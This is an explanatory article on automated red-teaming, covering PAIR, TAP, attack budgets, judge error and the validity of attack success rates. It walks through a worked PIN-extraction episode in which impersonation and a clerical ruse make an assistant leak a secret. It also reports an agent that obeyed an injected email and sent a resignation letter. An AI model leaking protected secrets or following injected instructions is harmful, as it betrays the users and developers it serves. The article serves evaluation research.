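# Language models as attackers in interactive safety evaluations: are the results valid?

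## How a language model attacks another model in a safety test

Red teaming is the practice of deliberately attacking a system to learn how it fails. Red teaming a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, means sending it inputs designed to bring out harmful or forbidden behaviour. *STAR* (2024), a paper on red-teaming methods, uses the term for any adversarial probing that helps people understand a system's failures and security problems. At first people did most of this work by hand. Developers and researchers now often give the job to a second language model, which writes an attack, receives the reply, and writes its next attack in response.

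The result of these tests is usually an attack success rate (ASR), roughly the share of forbidden behaviours that the attacker managed to bring out. AI companies publish ASRs in the safety reports for new models and use them to argue that a model is safer than the last one or safe enough to release. How informative an ASR is depends on details of the test set-up that the number alone does not show.

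### The parts of the test

The *target* is the model under test, or a whole product that contains a model. The *goal* is one forbidden behaviour, such as disclosing a password, and a test normally covers tens or hundreds of goals. The *attacker model* is the language model that receives the goal and writes the attacks. The *judge* decides whether an attack achieved the goal. The *attempt budget* is the limit on the attacker's queries, turns, retries and computing power for each goal. An *episode* is one attempt at one goal, over one or more turns.

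*Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) describes a typical recent set-up. A security team tested two models, using DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese open model, as the attacker and GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, as the judge. The limit was 20 turns. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the judge can also be a person, or a few lines of code that search the reply for certain words.

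The number of attempts the attacker gets is the easiest part of the test to overlook, and it can change the result a lot. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6%. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. A success rate against Opus 4.6 is therefore incomplete without the number of attempts and the environment.

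### One episode, turn by turn

Suppose a shop runs a customer-service assistant built on a language model. The shop's developer has put a staff PIN, 4827, in the assistant's standing instructions, with an order never to disclose it. In this episode, the attacking model has five turns to make the assistant reveal the PIN.

The attacker model receives the goal, a short description of the shop, and a running record of the conversation and the judge's verdicts, but not the PIN. The target receives its standing instructions and the customer's messages, neither of which mentions that the customer is a program. The judge receives the goal, the true PIN and the target's latest reply, and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure.

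On the first turn, the attacker model requests the PIN directly. The target declines on the grounds that only staff may have it, and the judge returns 0. That refusal is now in the attacker's record, so its second message poses as a new employee. The target declines again, but its reply reveals that the PIN has four digits and that the manager hands it out. The judge returns 0 because the PIN itself did not appear. The third message poses as a manager, and the target replies with a made-up PIN, 1234, so the judge returns 0 again. On the fourth turn, the attacker model drops the impersonation and requests help with a routine clerical task that involves the standing instructions. The reply contains the correct PIN, 4827, the judge returns 1, and the episode ends with one turn left. With a limit of three turns, the same attacker would have been recorded as failing against the same target.

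A judge that saw only the conversation could easily have accepted 1234, the number invented on the third turn, as a leak. *ACEA* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a platform that pits attack programs against defence programs, plants known secrets in the target so that the judge can tell a real leak from a plausible fabrication. It also records which component stopped each attack. Without that record, a tester who read only the final score could credit the wrong component. In one run of thirty rounds, a deliberately minimal defence finished with a perfect defence rate without blocking anything, because the model behind it declined all thirty attacks unaided.

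### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Most tests with model attackers look for either *jailbreaks* or *prompt injections*. A jailbreak is a user input that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse, for instance by presenting a dangerous request as part of a story. A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions that should have no authority over it.

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) divides prompt injections into direct ones, where the user tries to override the developer's instructions, and indirect ones, where the attack is in third-party material that the model reads while it works. The PIN episode is a direct injection. It would be indirect if the assistant also read product reviews and somebody posted one with a hidden command. The customer would then have no part in the attack, and the attacker would control only that review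 in the conversation.

Indirect injection matters most for agents, which are models that take actions such as sending email or running code. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack that the company's own attacker model found against Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent. The attacker model placed a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, followed its instructions, and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter. In a case like this, the judge has to check what the agent did, because the wording of its reply may reveal little.

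A tester needs a *threat model*, a statement of who the attacker is, what they want, what they can see and change, and what resources they have. An attacker model that may rewrite anything the target reads will succeed often, but its successes are little evidence of how often a criminal who can only post a review would succeed.

### Static tests and human attackers

The older and cheaper alternative is a *static test*, which replays a fixed list of attacks against every target. In the shop example, the tester would send the same hundred messages to every assistant and count the leaks. Because the messages are fixed in advance, none could exploit the target's slip about the manager. Static tests have the advantage of giving every target the same attacks. *AMT-X* (2026) grants that they offer strong comparability across models but argues that they systematically understate the risk from *adaptive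 attackers*, which change their attacks in response to the target or its defences.

AI4I (2026), whose security lab maintains an open-source attack toolkit, tested static and adaptive attacks on two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Static attacks, which disguised a request with ciphers, encodings or stock role-play, succeeded at most 0.2% of the time in roughly 50,000 attempts against each model. Almost all confirmed jailbreaks came from attackers that rewrote their prompts after a refusal, and these usually succeeded within the first one or two rewrites. A developer who had run only the static attacks would have judged these two models much safer.

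Static tests remain useful for checking that old faults stay fixed. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, then ran new rounds of attacks with its latest internal attacker models.

People are adaptive attackers too, and Anthropic includes a live bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find faults, among its tests against such attackers. The main drawback of using people is cost. Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) released 38,961 attacks by human red-teamers, a large collection for its time. A model attacker can produce more than that in an afternoon, and nobody has to spend the day reading abusive text.

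### Where model attackers came from

The method dates from February 2022, when Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind published *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. They wanted to supplement manual testing, which they considered too expensive to find enough failures. One language model wrote questions, a chatbot answered them, and a classifier flagged offensive answers. Given only a one-line instruction, the attacker wrote half a million questions, of which 18,444 (3.7%) drew offensive replies.

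The researchers then trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for drawing offensive replies from the chatbot. The most aggressive version succeeded more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". It had learned to exploit mainly one fault, by asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible.

In most of these experiments, the attacker wrote its question without seeing any reply from the chatbot. Perez and colleagues also ran an early form of the interactive test, in which the two models alternated for up to 16 turns, with the attacker's messages based on the conversation so far. Offensive replies tended to become more frequent as the dialogue went on. The attacker, chatbot and classifier were all versions of Gopher, DeepMind's own language model, a detail that drew little notice at the time but matters for what follows.

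The loop in the PIN episode took its familiar form in PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), which Chao, Robey and colleagues introduced in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023). The experimenters instruct an off-the-shelf model to act as the attacker, without any further training. After each failure, the attacker receives its own prompt, the target's response and the judge's score, and tries again. Unlike the shop assistant, the target in PAIR has no memory of earlier prompts. The standard setup ran 30 parallel streams of three attempts each, so at most 90 queries per goal. With Mixtral, an open model, as the attacker, PAIR jailbroke GPT-4 on 48% of 100 goals, Vicuna (an open chatbot) on 88%, and Claude 2 on none. The main rival technique, which searches for strings of characters that get past a model's safeguards, used about 256,000 queries per goal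 and needed access to the target's internals.

Chao and colleagues also tested their judges against three human experts on 100 prompts and responses. Llama Guard, the judge they chose, wrongly flagged 7% of the harmless cases as jailbreaks and missed 47% of the actual jailbreaks. The net effect on the final attack success rate is hard to determine. Missed jailbreaks lower the rate, but false alarms raise it, and each of an attacker's 90 tries is another chance for one.

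*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduced TAP, or Tree of Attacks with Pruning, a few weeks after PAIR. TAP explores several branches of revisions, while PAIR follows a single chain. In each round, the attacker model writes several variants of an attack, an evaluator model discards those that look unlikely to work, and the rest go to the target. The best-scoring variants become the starting points for the next round. TAP succeeded on 90% of goals against GPT-4 with an average of 28.8 queries, compared with 60% and 37.7 queries for the best earlier method. When Mehrotra and colleagues switched off the branching, success against GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48% because the search was worse, not because the target was safer.

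By then every group had its own goals, judges and settings. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) counted at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier work and showed that one neglected setting, the maximum length of the target's reply, could change the ASR by up to 30%. The benchmark set 510 harmful behaviours and a common scoring procedure, and ran 18 attack methods, including PAIR, TAP and two of the 2022 question generators, against 33 models. Every model was vulnerable to at least one attack, but none of the attacks worked well on all the models. *AMT-X* classes HarmBench as a static dataset, which fits its list of behaviours but fits PAIR and TAP less well, because they write new attacks for each target.

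### The present range

Attackers that rely only on instructions, as in PAIR, are still common, though the instructions have become more elaborate. The test in *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* used a variant of Crescendo, a method that starts with an innocent conversation and gradually escalates. Shen and colleagues describe other attackers that choose from a set of known techniques, or store strategies that worked and reuse them on later goals.

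Reinforcement learning is again being used to train attackers, now on a far larger scale. The attacker that OpenAI built for Atlas can send a draft attack to a simulator, receive a full trace of the agent's reasoning and actions, and revise the draft several times before settling on a final version. OpenAI deliberately gave its attacker the reasoning traces, which outside attackers do not get, to find faults before criminals do. As a result, its success rate does not directly estimate that of any other attacker.

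The newest attackers are agents. OpenAI's GPT-Red, for example, has a command line and a tool for querying the target, so it can write programs that generate attacks.

### What developers do with the scores

The simplest use of these attacks is to find faults and fix them. When the Atlas attacker found a new class of prompt injections, OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against them and shipped it to all users. For this purpose, the score and the attacker's method hardly matter, because one genuine success proves that the fault exists.

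When a test compares models, the attacker must also be equally hard on each one, which is difficult to guarantee when it writes different attacks for each. This condition applies to Anthropic's reports that Claude Mythos 5 was broadly comparable to two earlier models in its resistance to attacks on agents, and that it had the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, an outside security company. It also applies to Anthropic's later, similar comparison of Mythos 5.1 with Mythos 5 in multi-turn conversations.

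The attacker's ability matters most in release decisions, because the argument for release often rests on what the attacker failed to find. In its case for releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI cited more than 700,000 GPU-hours (measured in equivalents of Nvidia's A100 chip) of automated search for universal jailbreaks, alongside work by human experts. This search is reassuring only to the extent that the attacker was capable of finding the jailbreaks that matter, which can't be determined from the number of hours.

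### Reliability and validity

In measurement theory, a test is *reliable* if it gives about the same result when repeated on an unchanged target. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) cautions that two results can also differ because the target changed between tests. This can happen with commercial models, since developers can update them without notice.

*Validity* is the extent to which a score supports the conclusion that somebody draws from it. It depends on how a test is used, so the same test can be valid for finding faults and invalid for ranking models. *SPHERE* (2025) notes that a measure can be reliable without being valid. For example, the "invisible" attacker of 2022 might well have produced the same 40% every week, but that figure would still have been close to worthless as an estimate of how often the chatbot would offend a determined troublemaker.

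Official guidance on tests of this kind is still limited. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on a draft from NIST, the US standards agency, states that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations are only beginning to emerge. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes red-team testing from its scope.

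For a test in which one model attacks another, four questions matter most:

- Is the score repeatable? Chao and colleagues deliberately ran their attacker with random variation, to encourage it to explore, so two runs of the same test contain different attacks.
- Does the attacker cover the threats? An attacker that keeps returning to one trick, or that only ever poses as a customer, leaves the other routes untested.
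- Is the attacker as strong as real adversaries? It may be weaker than a patient expert, or it may have access that no outsider could get.
- Is the attacker independent of the target? In 2022 both were Gopher. Today a developer may use its own models to attack its own models, and then train the target on the attacks that worked.

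## What the attack success rate measures

An attack success rate (ASR) describes what happened in one test, with one list of goals and one attacker. People usually want to know something broader, such as how the target will fare against attacks that nobody has tried yet. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore treat an ASR as an estimate of a quantity that nobody can observe in full, much as a pollster treats the answers of a thousand voters. They call that quantity the attack success probability. They argue that a comparison of two ASRs is sound when the quantities being estimated are comparable and both estimates are accurate, and that many published comparisons fail at least one of these conditions.

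### What fixes the quantity

Three things determine what an ASR estimates. The *success criteria* define which replies or actions count as the forbidden behaviour. In the shop example, the tester must decide whether only revealing the full PIN counts, or whether revealing that it has four digits also counts. The *goal distribution* is the population of forbidden requests that the tester cares about. The goals in the test are a sample from this population, so if they are badly chosen, the ASR estimates the wrong thing. The *conditions* are everything else about the attack: what information the attacker has, what it can change, how it works, and what resources it may use.

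The attacker model and its attempt limit are therefore part of the test conditions. A tester who uses a newer attacker model, or raises the limit from three turns to five, changes what the test measures, even if the target stays the same. In the PIN episode, the pass under a three-turn limit and the failure under a five-turn limit are both correct, because the first is an estimate for attackers who give up after three messages and the second is for attackers who continue for up to five.

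The attack success rate also depends on the target's configuration. According to SecurityWeek, Fable 5 automatically falls back to the less capable Opus 4.8 in sensitive areas such as cybersecurity. A tester who attacks Fable 5 in those areas may be collecting replies from Opus 4.8.

Chouldechova and colleagues compare careless use of ASRs to a medical trial that reports three-year survival under the old treatment and two-year survival under the new one. Enrolling more patients would make both figures more precise, but comparing them still wouldn't show which treatment was better. Similarly, a drop in ASR from 12% to 6% between a developer's two models doesn't show that the second is harder to attack if the attacker had 50 attempts per goal against the first and 10 against the second.

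### How retries raise the score

Most published attack success rates (ASRs) measure the share of goals achieved, not the share of attacks that succeed. A goal often counts as achieved if any one attempt succeeds, so the number of attempts strongly affects the ASR.

Let p be the chance that a single attempt achieves a given goal. The attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent of one another, K of them all fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so the chance of at least one success is

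1 − (1 − p)^K.

If an attack has a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%. The attack and the target are the same whether there is one attempt or 392.

The number 392 comes from a real comparison. Huang and colleagues introduced a jailbreak, Generation Exploitation, that leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly a model picks its words. They reported an ASR of 0.89 for it on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta, against 0.31 for GCG, the string-searching alternative to PAIR. But Generation Exploitation sampled eight replies under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. GCG was given only one reply per goal. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that this compares a best-of-392 score with a single-reply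 score, so it can't show which method is better.

They then reran the experiment on the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat, drawing 49 replies to each of 100 goals under every setting. The one-shot ASR stayed near 0.2 except at the very highest levels of randomness, but the share of goals with at least one success in 49 replies climbed as randomness increased. More randomness had lowered the chance of success on many goals and raised it on many others from practically zero to slightly above zero, so the average barely moved. Repeated attempts magnify those small increases. A goal whose chance of success per reply rises from 0 to 5% has a 92% chance of at least one success in 49 replies.

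Sending a plain request many times can succeed about as often as a clever attack. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods, giving each about 50 attempts per goal. As a baseline, they sent each request once in plain form, and 0.31 of the goals succeeded on Llama 2 7B Chat. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 plain requests 50 times each, at high randomness, and reached 0.83. The best of the 17 methods had scored 0.88, and most of the others were below 0.6. The two groups used different judges, so the gap between 0.83 and 0.88 means little, and some of the 160 requests were harmless enough that a safe model could reasonably answer them. Still, a tester who gives an attacker model 50 attempts should also send the plain request 50 times, to check whether the attacker model's prompts achieve more than repetition alone.

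Applying the formula to an average ASR can mislead, because p differs from goal to goal. Suppose two targets are each tested on 100 goals, and each has a one-shot ASR of 1%. If every goal has a 1% chance of success per attempt against the first target, 392 attempts at each goal break about 98 of them. If one goal always succeeds against the second target and the other 99 never do, the same number of attempts breaks only one. A tester can't distinguish these targets from the one-shot ASR alone.

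The figures for Opus 4.6 in the previous section show a milder version of this. If the 17.8% chance of success on a single attempt had applied to every goal, and attempts had been independent, the success rate would have passed 99% within 25 attempts. It was only 78.6% after 200, which suggests that some attack scenarios were far harder than others.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn this into a forecasting method. They attack each goal a modest number of times, n, and fit a curve (a Beta distribution) to the spread of success chances across goals. Under this model, the share of goals still unbroken shrinks as a power of the number of attempts N:

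ASR at N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR at n) × (n/N)^a.

The exponent a comes from the fitted curve. It is small when many goals have a near-zero chance of success per attempt, and the attack success rate then rises slowly. For instance, if attacks have succeeded on 60% of goals after 100 attempts and a is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 84%.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 goals with three attackers, two targets and two judges. From 100 attempts per goal, they predicted the ASR at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler approach, which plugs each goal's observed success rate p into 1 − (1 − p)^N, was off by 12.04 points because it treats any goal with no successes in the first 100 attempts as impossible.

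The ranking of attackers can also change with the number of attempts allowed. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a method that randomly changes letters did worse on the first attempt than ADV-LLM, a model trained to write adversarial text, but had overtaken it by the 15th. Any claim that one attacker is stronger than another therefore has to specify the number of attempts.

Both formulas assume that each attempt starts from scratch, which is false within an episode of PAIR or TAP. In the PIN episode, the fourth message worked partly because the attacker had learned from three refusals. The formulas can still apply to whole episodes if the attacker carries nothing over from one episode to the next.

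### What a failed search leaves open

One genuine success proves that a weakness exists. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red teaming an "existence proof" and exempt it from most of their criticism.

Failure is much weaker evidence than success. Suppose an attacker makes 200 independent attempts at one goal and fails every time. Its chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 1.5%, because an attacker with that chance would fail 200 times in a row about 5% of the time. The same attacker would almost certainly succeed within 1,000 attempts. More failures would lower this bound, but only for attackers like the one in the test. An attacker who uses a different method has a different chance of success, which the test didn't measure.

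*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), an AI4I study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, used 7,826 goals across ten categories of harm. One attack, which rewrote each request in a persuasive style without feedback from the target, broke Fable 5 on 42 goals (0.54%). TAP, a branching search, broke it on 477 of the same goals (6.10%). A tester who ran only the persuasion attack could correctly report that Fable 5 resisted it more than 99% of the time. That result would not put an upper limit on the risk from automated attackers, because TAP succeeded about eleven times as often.

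In the same study, static attacks, which used six fixed ways of disguising a request, had an ASR of 0.18% against Opus 4.8, compared with 11.51% for TAP, but the two rates have different units. The static figure is a share of attempts (85 successes in 46,956, with each goal attacked six times). TAP's figure is a share of goals, and each of its "attempts" is an entire search. If all 85 static successes fell on different goals, the static attacks would have broken 1.1% of the goals. TAP's success rate would then be about ten times as high as the static rate, rather than about sixty times.

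Proving that even one jailbreak exists requires agreement on what counts as a jailbreak. Shortly after Fable 5's launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it with prompts alone. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic disputed the claim, saying it was not a real jailbreak. More attempts can't settle this kind of disagreement, because the two sides define success differently.

### When the judge is wrong

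The success criteria represent an ideal judgment, something like the verdict of an expert with unlimited time. The judge is a less expensive substitute, and its errors directly affect the score.

Let α be the true attack success probability, the share of goals on which the attack really succeeds. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it marks as successes. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly marks as successes. The judge therefore flags TPR × α of the goals correctly and FPR × (1 − α) of them by mistake, and the expected score is the sum:

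E(ASR) = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally safe systems can get different scores. The attack truly succeeds half the time against both (α = 0.5), and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The expected ASR is nevertheless 0.46 for system A and 0.60 for system B. The difference lies in the kind of mistake:

| | TPR | FPR | Accuracy | Expected ASR |
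|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| System B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The judge misses many successful attacks on system A and counts many failed attacks on system B as successes, perhaps because B tends to open its refusals in a friendly way. A customer who saw only the scores would conclude that A was safer by 14 points.

False alarms matter most when the target is hard to attack. If the true attack success rate is 2% and the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05, the expected score is 6.7%, and nearly three quarters of the recorded successes are false. As models become harder to attack, a judge that was adequate for the previous generation can end up recording mostly false successes.

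In practice, the choice of judge has changed which model had the higher attack success rate (ASR). Chouldechova and colleagues cite results from Andriushchenko and colleagues, who scored the same attack with two judges. A rule-based judge gave an ASR of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

A tester who knows both error rates can calculate the true value: α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR). For both systems in the table, this gives 0.5. But the rates must be measured separately for each combination of target and attack type, which requires people to label a sample of replies for each one. Chouldechova and colleagues found that jailbreaking studies rarely do this.

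*When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choice of judge affects the ASR in Garak, an open-source scanner that security teams use. Garak sends a model large numbers of attacks and reports an ASR for each category. Most of its built-in judges are simple rules, such as a search for typical refusal phrases. The researchers ran 25 attack categories against three models (Mistral-Small, Command A and GPT-5-mini), repeated each scan three times, and collected about 23,000 replies. They then had Grok-4.1 judge the same replies, so any change in the ASR came from the judge.

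Garak's own judges and Grok-4.1 disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of the 25 categories. They disagreed on more than half in six categories, and on 97% in one of these, Misleading. To find out which judge was right, Erez and colleagues had GPT-5.2 check every reply in the 22 categories. Garak's judges agreed with GPT-5.2 on 72% of replies and Grok-4.1 on 89%, although Garak's simple rules did better in four categories. Changing the judge could raise or lower a category's reported attack success rate by up to 33 percentage points.

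The 72% and 89% figures measure agreement with GPT-5.2, which is also a language model, so its labels needed checking. The first author labelled 200 replies by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them. This is decent support for its labels, though the only annotator knew what the study was about. The main result doesn't depend on this check, since two judges that disagree on 97% of replies can't both be right.

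### How an attacker finds the judge's mistakes

In a scan like Garak's, the judge usually scores the attack after it is over. In many interactive tests, it also guides the attacker during the attack, which makes the judge's errors more damaging.

Repeated attempts can inflate the ASR by giving the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a target never does anything harmful, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its replies. With 90 attempts per goal, PAIR's standard budget, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99^90, so the measured ASR would be about 60%. This is the retry formula with the judge's error rate in place of the attacker's chance of success per attempt.

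In practice, the judge's false alarms cluster in certain kinds of reply, such as one that opens agreeably and then supplies nothing useful. Fooling the judge in this way is sometimes easier than breaking the target. An attacker that receives a score after every attempt can drift towards prompts that produce these replies, even if nobody intends it to, because it keeps whatever raises the score and can't distinguish a mistaken high score from a deserved one.

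*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests for this effect using more than 6,000 human-labelled replies, covering five attack methods, four open models and 100 goals from HarmBench. In one comparison, Best-of-N, which makes random changes to the letters of a request up to 10,000 times per goal, appeared to be the strongest attack. It dropped to last place after the researchers corrected each score for the share of flagged replies that were actually harmful. Human ratings of harm also stayed roughly flat as the attacks progressed, so further optimisation did not reliably produce more harmful replies.

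*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports how well a judge called JailJudge separated harmful from harmless replies under attacks on Llama-3.1-8B. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, JailJudge scored 0.64 against GCG and 0.48 against a version of GCG that uses a judge's verdicts to improve its attacks. The comparison covers only one judge and one target, but the drop is in the expected direction.

The paper's title overstates its finding a little. The judges performed only slightly better than chance on replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. Most plain refusals, which are common and easy to recognise, never entered the sample. A judge with this record could still be right about most replies in a test, but its accuracy matters most on flagged replies because those are the ones an ASR counts.

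The problem gets worse if somebody attacks the judge. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) reports that optimised attacks with long suffixes could substantially inflate the scores model judges gave.

One remedy is to let one judge guide the attacker and another decide the final score. When Chouldechova and colleagues tried this in their replication of Generation Exploitation, the ASR was only modestly lower than with one judge doing both jobs. That may be less reassuring than it seems, because the two judges had the same kind of training, on different data, and could share blind spots. A judge may also favour replies from its own model family. Panels of judges have a similar weakness, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* found goals on which the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. It recommends collecting several flagged replies for each goal before counting a success,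 which removes much of the advantage an attacker gets from a single false alarm.

### One study under two panels

In the AI4I study, a panel of judges reviewed the apparent successes after each attack. Franco later changed the panel, so the study offers an unusual chance to see how much the choice of final judges matters.

The attacker was Qwen3-32B, an open model with its tendency to refuse removed. PAIR could make up to 12 revisions in each of 8 parallel streams, and TAP searched three rounds deep. Qwen3.7 Max rated each reply during the attack, and the attacker used the ratings to decide what to try next. Afterwards, a panel of three models reviewed every apparent success. Two of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT 5.5, had not rated the replies before, but the third was Qwen3.7 Max, which had flagged the successes itself. In the original version of June 2026, a success counted if at least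 two of the three models confirmed it. By this rule, TAP succeeded on 11.51% of goals against Opus 4.8 and 6.10% against Fable 5.

One member of this panel confirmed 99–100% of the cases it reviewed, so a success needed only one vote from the other two. For the revised version of the paper, Franco replaced the panel with five judges from five companies and required four of them to agree. TAP's success rate, measured over the same 7,826 goals, fell to 8.52% against Opus 4.8 and 5.02% against Fable 5. Roughly a quarter of TAP's original successes against Opus 4.8 had depended on the lenient panel.

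The five-judge panel confirmed only 15.5% of PAIR's apparent successes against Opus 4.8, compared with 54.4% for TAP. PAIR's final ASR was 7.66%, which implies that the scoring model guiding it had flagged about 49% of the goals as successes. The same scoring model guided both attacks, so the difference probably comes from the attacks themselves. PAIR could submit up to 96 prompts per goal to the scoring model, which created many more chances for a false positive than TAP's shallower search. PAIR also covered fewer types of harm, which may explain part of the gap.

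A strict panel reviews only the replies that the scoring model has flagged, so it can remove false alarms but can't recover successes that the scoring model missed. Franco calls the reported rates lower bounds for this reason. They are lower bounds only if the panel's remaining false alarms are fewer than the missed successes, and nobody has had people check a large sample of the panel's verdicts.

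The revised version also adds Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, and shows how the scores change with the number of judges who must agree. The figures below combine TAP and the persuasion attack:

| Judges who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
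| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 has the lowest attack success rate (ASR) in every row, so the judging rule doesn't affect its place in the ranking. The rule does affect the order of the other two. Opus 4.8 has the highest ASR if one vote is enough, and Fable 5.1 has the highest if three or more must agree. The absolute numbers depend on the rule even more than the ranking does, with Opus 4.8's ASR being either 10% or 1% depending on how much agreement the tester requires.

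The comparison with Fable 5.1 has another problem, which no panel can fix. Franco tested Fable 5.1 with a newer attacker model, Qwen3.8-27B, which had become available by then. Some of the increase from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 may therefore be due to the change of attacker. Franco acknowledges this and defends the direction of the result but not its exact size. Rerunning Fable 5 with the new attacker would show how much the change mattered, as Franco notes, but nobody had done so when the revised version came out.

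Finally, a model can have a low ASR because it replies safely or because it doesn't reply at all. Fable 5 returned an empty reply to nearly half of the attack prompts in this comparison, while Opus 4.8 answered 91% of them. Among the TAP attacks that drew a reply, the success rates were almost equal, at 9.74% for Fable 5 and 10.13% for Opus 4.8. Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage under TAP comes largely from declining to engage. An empty reply does prevent harmful output, so the lower ASR is real, but it would be a poor predictor of the model's ASR if a developer later made it less cautious. That inference is itself uncertain, because the two models answered different sets of prompts, which may not have been equally dangerous.

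### How serious a success is

A judge that returns 1 or 0 gives the same mark to a muddled outline of an attack and to a working exploit. Human labellers often do the same. The labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a reply as harmful if the target tried to comply, even when the code it wrote would not run. This is a reasonable test of whether a model will refuse, but a poor measure of how much damage the reply could do.

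The same jailbreak can also reduce some targets' abilities more than others'. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's models and measured how well the models performed on five benchmarks afterwards. Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost 33.1% of its performance on average, while Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning effort, lost 7.7%. An ASR of 10% against Opus 4.6 is therefore more worrying than the same ASR against Haiku 4.5, because Opus is more capable to begin with and keeps more of that capability once jailbroken. The ASR could stay flat across model generations while the harm from each successful attack grew.

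There is no agreed way to grade the severity of a jailbreak. Anthropic published an early draft of one, for cybersecurity only, when it redeployed Fable 5. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools that they already have.
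- Breadth: how many different offensive tasks the same technique works on.
- Ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

The sum of the four scores determines a provisional level. A jailbreak with no capability gain is rated CJS-0, regardless of its other qualities. Otherwise, reviewers may raise the provisional level but not lower it. They might raise it if one output is dangerous enough on its own, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, or if the developer has no quick way to fix the weakness.

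An ordinary ASR hides several of these distinctions. Suppose an attacker achieves 40 of 100 goals. It may have found one trick that works on all 40, or 40 separate tricks that work once each. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish universal attacks from goal-specific ones for this reason, and the two cases would score very differently on breadth. A tester could usually tell which it was from the test's logs, since they contain every prompt, and could also see how quickly the attacker succeeded. The quick successes in Franco's study, mostly within one or two rewrites, suggest that the techniques were not hard to find. A tester could report both facts alongside the ASR with almost no extra work.

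Capability gain is harder to judge from a log because it depends on what other tools and sources already provide. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell then, when no other tool could, would have rated as serious. The same jailbreak today rates CJS-0 because every scanner already detects the flaw, even though the model's output is essentially the same. A severity-weighted ASR could therefore fall from one year to the next with no change in the target, attacker or judge, because the same information had become easier to get elsewhere.

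## Whether the result can be reproduced

A tester can run a test twice in one afternoon, with the same goals, attempt budget and judge, and get two different attack success rates (ASRs). How much this matters depends on what the tester wants to repeat. Repeating the identical set-up shows how much the score varies by chance, and repeating the method with another attacker model shows how much the score depends on the attacker. Repeating the test six months later may be impossible, because developers update and withdraw their models.

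### Why a conversation varies more than a list

At each step, a language model gives every possible next word a probability, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws an unlikely word. In an interactive test, the attacker, the target and the judge may all work this way.

A small early difference can change the rest of an interactive test, whereas an unusual sample in a static test affects only one reply. In the PIN episode, the attacker model posed as a manager after the target mentioned a manager in its second refusal. If the target had refused without mentioning a manager, the attacker's third message and the rest of the episode would have been different.

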